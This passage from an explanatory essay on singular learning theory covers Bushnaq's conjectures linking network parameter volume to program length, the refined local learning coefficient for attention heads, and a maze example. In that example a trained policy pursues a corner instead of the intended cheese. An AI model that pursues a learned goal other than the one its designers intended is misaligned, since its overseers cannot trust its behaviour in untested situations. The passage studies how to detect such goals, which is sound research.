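Restricting the inputs used to define $M_\epsilon$ can enlarge the region and tighten the bound. *From SLT to AIT* gives the example of an image classifier that will never receive pictures above a certain brightness, so the definition can leave those pictures out.

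### What remains conjecture

Bushnaq proves the bound but leaves open how large $C_\epsilon$ is for real networks. He asks whether it grows like

$$C_\epsilon \approx \lambda'\log_2\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}$$

for small tolerances, with some number $\lambda'$ that plays the role of a learning coefficient for all inputs. If so, the best tolerance for $n$ examples would be $\lambda'/(n\ln 2)$, and the cost of locating the network would grow like $\lambda'\log_2 n$. He also asks whether the noisy sampling that estimates $\lambda$ could estimate this cost. One obstacle is that the sampler works with an average loss, while $M_\epsilon$ depends on the worst input, which could be hard to find.

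The first of two further conjectures about networks and programs is that a Bayesian learner over programs does about as well as one over networks, apart from the extra information needed to describe the network's architecture. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true, because a program with enough time and memory can simulate a network.

The second conjecture, which runs in the opposite direction, is that if a program of $K$ bits predicts well, a network learner would lose at most about $K$ bits more than the program, plus a fixed number of bits for simulating a computer. This would connect volume to program length, so a goal with a short description would be guaranteed a certain share of parameter space. Bushnaq expects the conjecture to be false for arbitrary architectures, because his derivation also counts a family of polynomials as an architecture, and he doubts that random polynomials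 behave much like random programs.

He tried and failed to prove the second conjecture for transformers that write out their reasoning, which can simulate a computer. A short program leaves most of the network unused, and the proof needs the unused weights to be free to take any value. But a spare neuron stays out of the computation only if its bias is negative enough to keep it inactive, which restricts its weights. Together, these restrictions lower a program's guaranteed share of the prior from $2^{-K}$ to $2^{-cK}$, where $c$ is a constant greater than 1. If $c$ were 2, a 1,000-bit program would be guaranteed only $2^{-2000}$ of the prior instead of $2^{-1000}$.

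### Choosing a wider reference distribution

A less demanding alternative is to keep the average but take it over more inputs. In AXRP episode *38.2* (2024), Jesse Hoogland asks how the geometry around a trained model changes when the model is evaluated on different data. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2024) defines a version of the LLC for any chosen data distribution and part of a network.

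Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC of attention heads in a small language model, the components that move information between positions in a text. Two heads that continue repeated sequences had almost the same estimate on the ordinary training text, but one had a significantly higher estimate than the other on computer code. When the researchers disabled each head in turn, they found that the head with the higher estimate mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. Estimating the LLC on a different distribution can therefore reveal differences that don't show up in the average over the training data.

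For the two maze policies, the result depends on what counts as an error. If researchers add mazes where the cheese has been moved and score them by the intended goal, the corner policy no longer has minimal loss, so the loss alone distinguishes the two policies. The corner policy's LLC is then undefined because nearby parameter settings have lower loss.

Researchers could instead measure departures from each network's own behavior, as Scherlis and Belrose did, and compare the policies without deciding which is right. For the two-weight agent, this gives $\lambda = 1$ for both policies, so they remain tied. The tie might break in a larger network, because a corner-seeker can ignore the cheese and may leave more weights free even when the cheese moves.

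Such a difference in $\lambda$ would still not give the posterior odds, because more corner mazes reduce the tolerance only for behavior in corner mazes. The odds depend on the volume, under the prior and at a fixed tolerance, of the parameter settings that fit the training data and also send the agent to the corner when the cheese has moved. If that volume is $2^{10}$ times the corresponding volume for cheese, a difference of 10 bits, a Bayesian learner favors the corner by about 1,000 to 1, and further training on corner mazes leaves the odds unchanged.

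Someone also has to choose the wider distribution. If it omits moved cheese, the tie returns. If it includes every possible input, such as images of random noise, most of the bits may specify behavior that nobody cares about. The frequency of each input also matters, because an average can hide a rare situation in which an error would do serious harm. The designer may not be able to list the relevant inputs in advance. In reinforcement learning, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out, an agent's actions shape the data it receives, so two agents with different goals may encounter different situations.

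The main practical advantage of the comparison based on an agent's own behavior is that choosing inputs is easier than supplying correct rewards for them. But a designer who can generate mazes with moved cheese can also test a trained agent in them. The volume calculation would be more useful before training, when there is no agent to test, or for situations that researchers can describe but can't safely stage.
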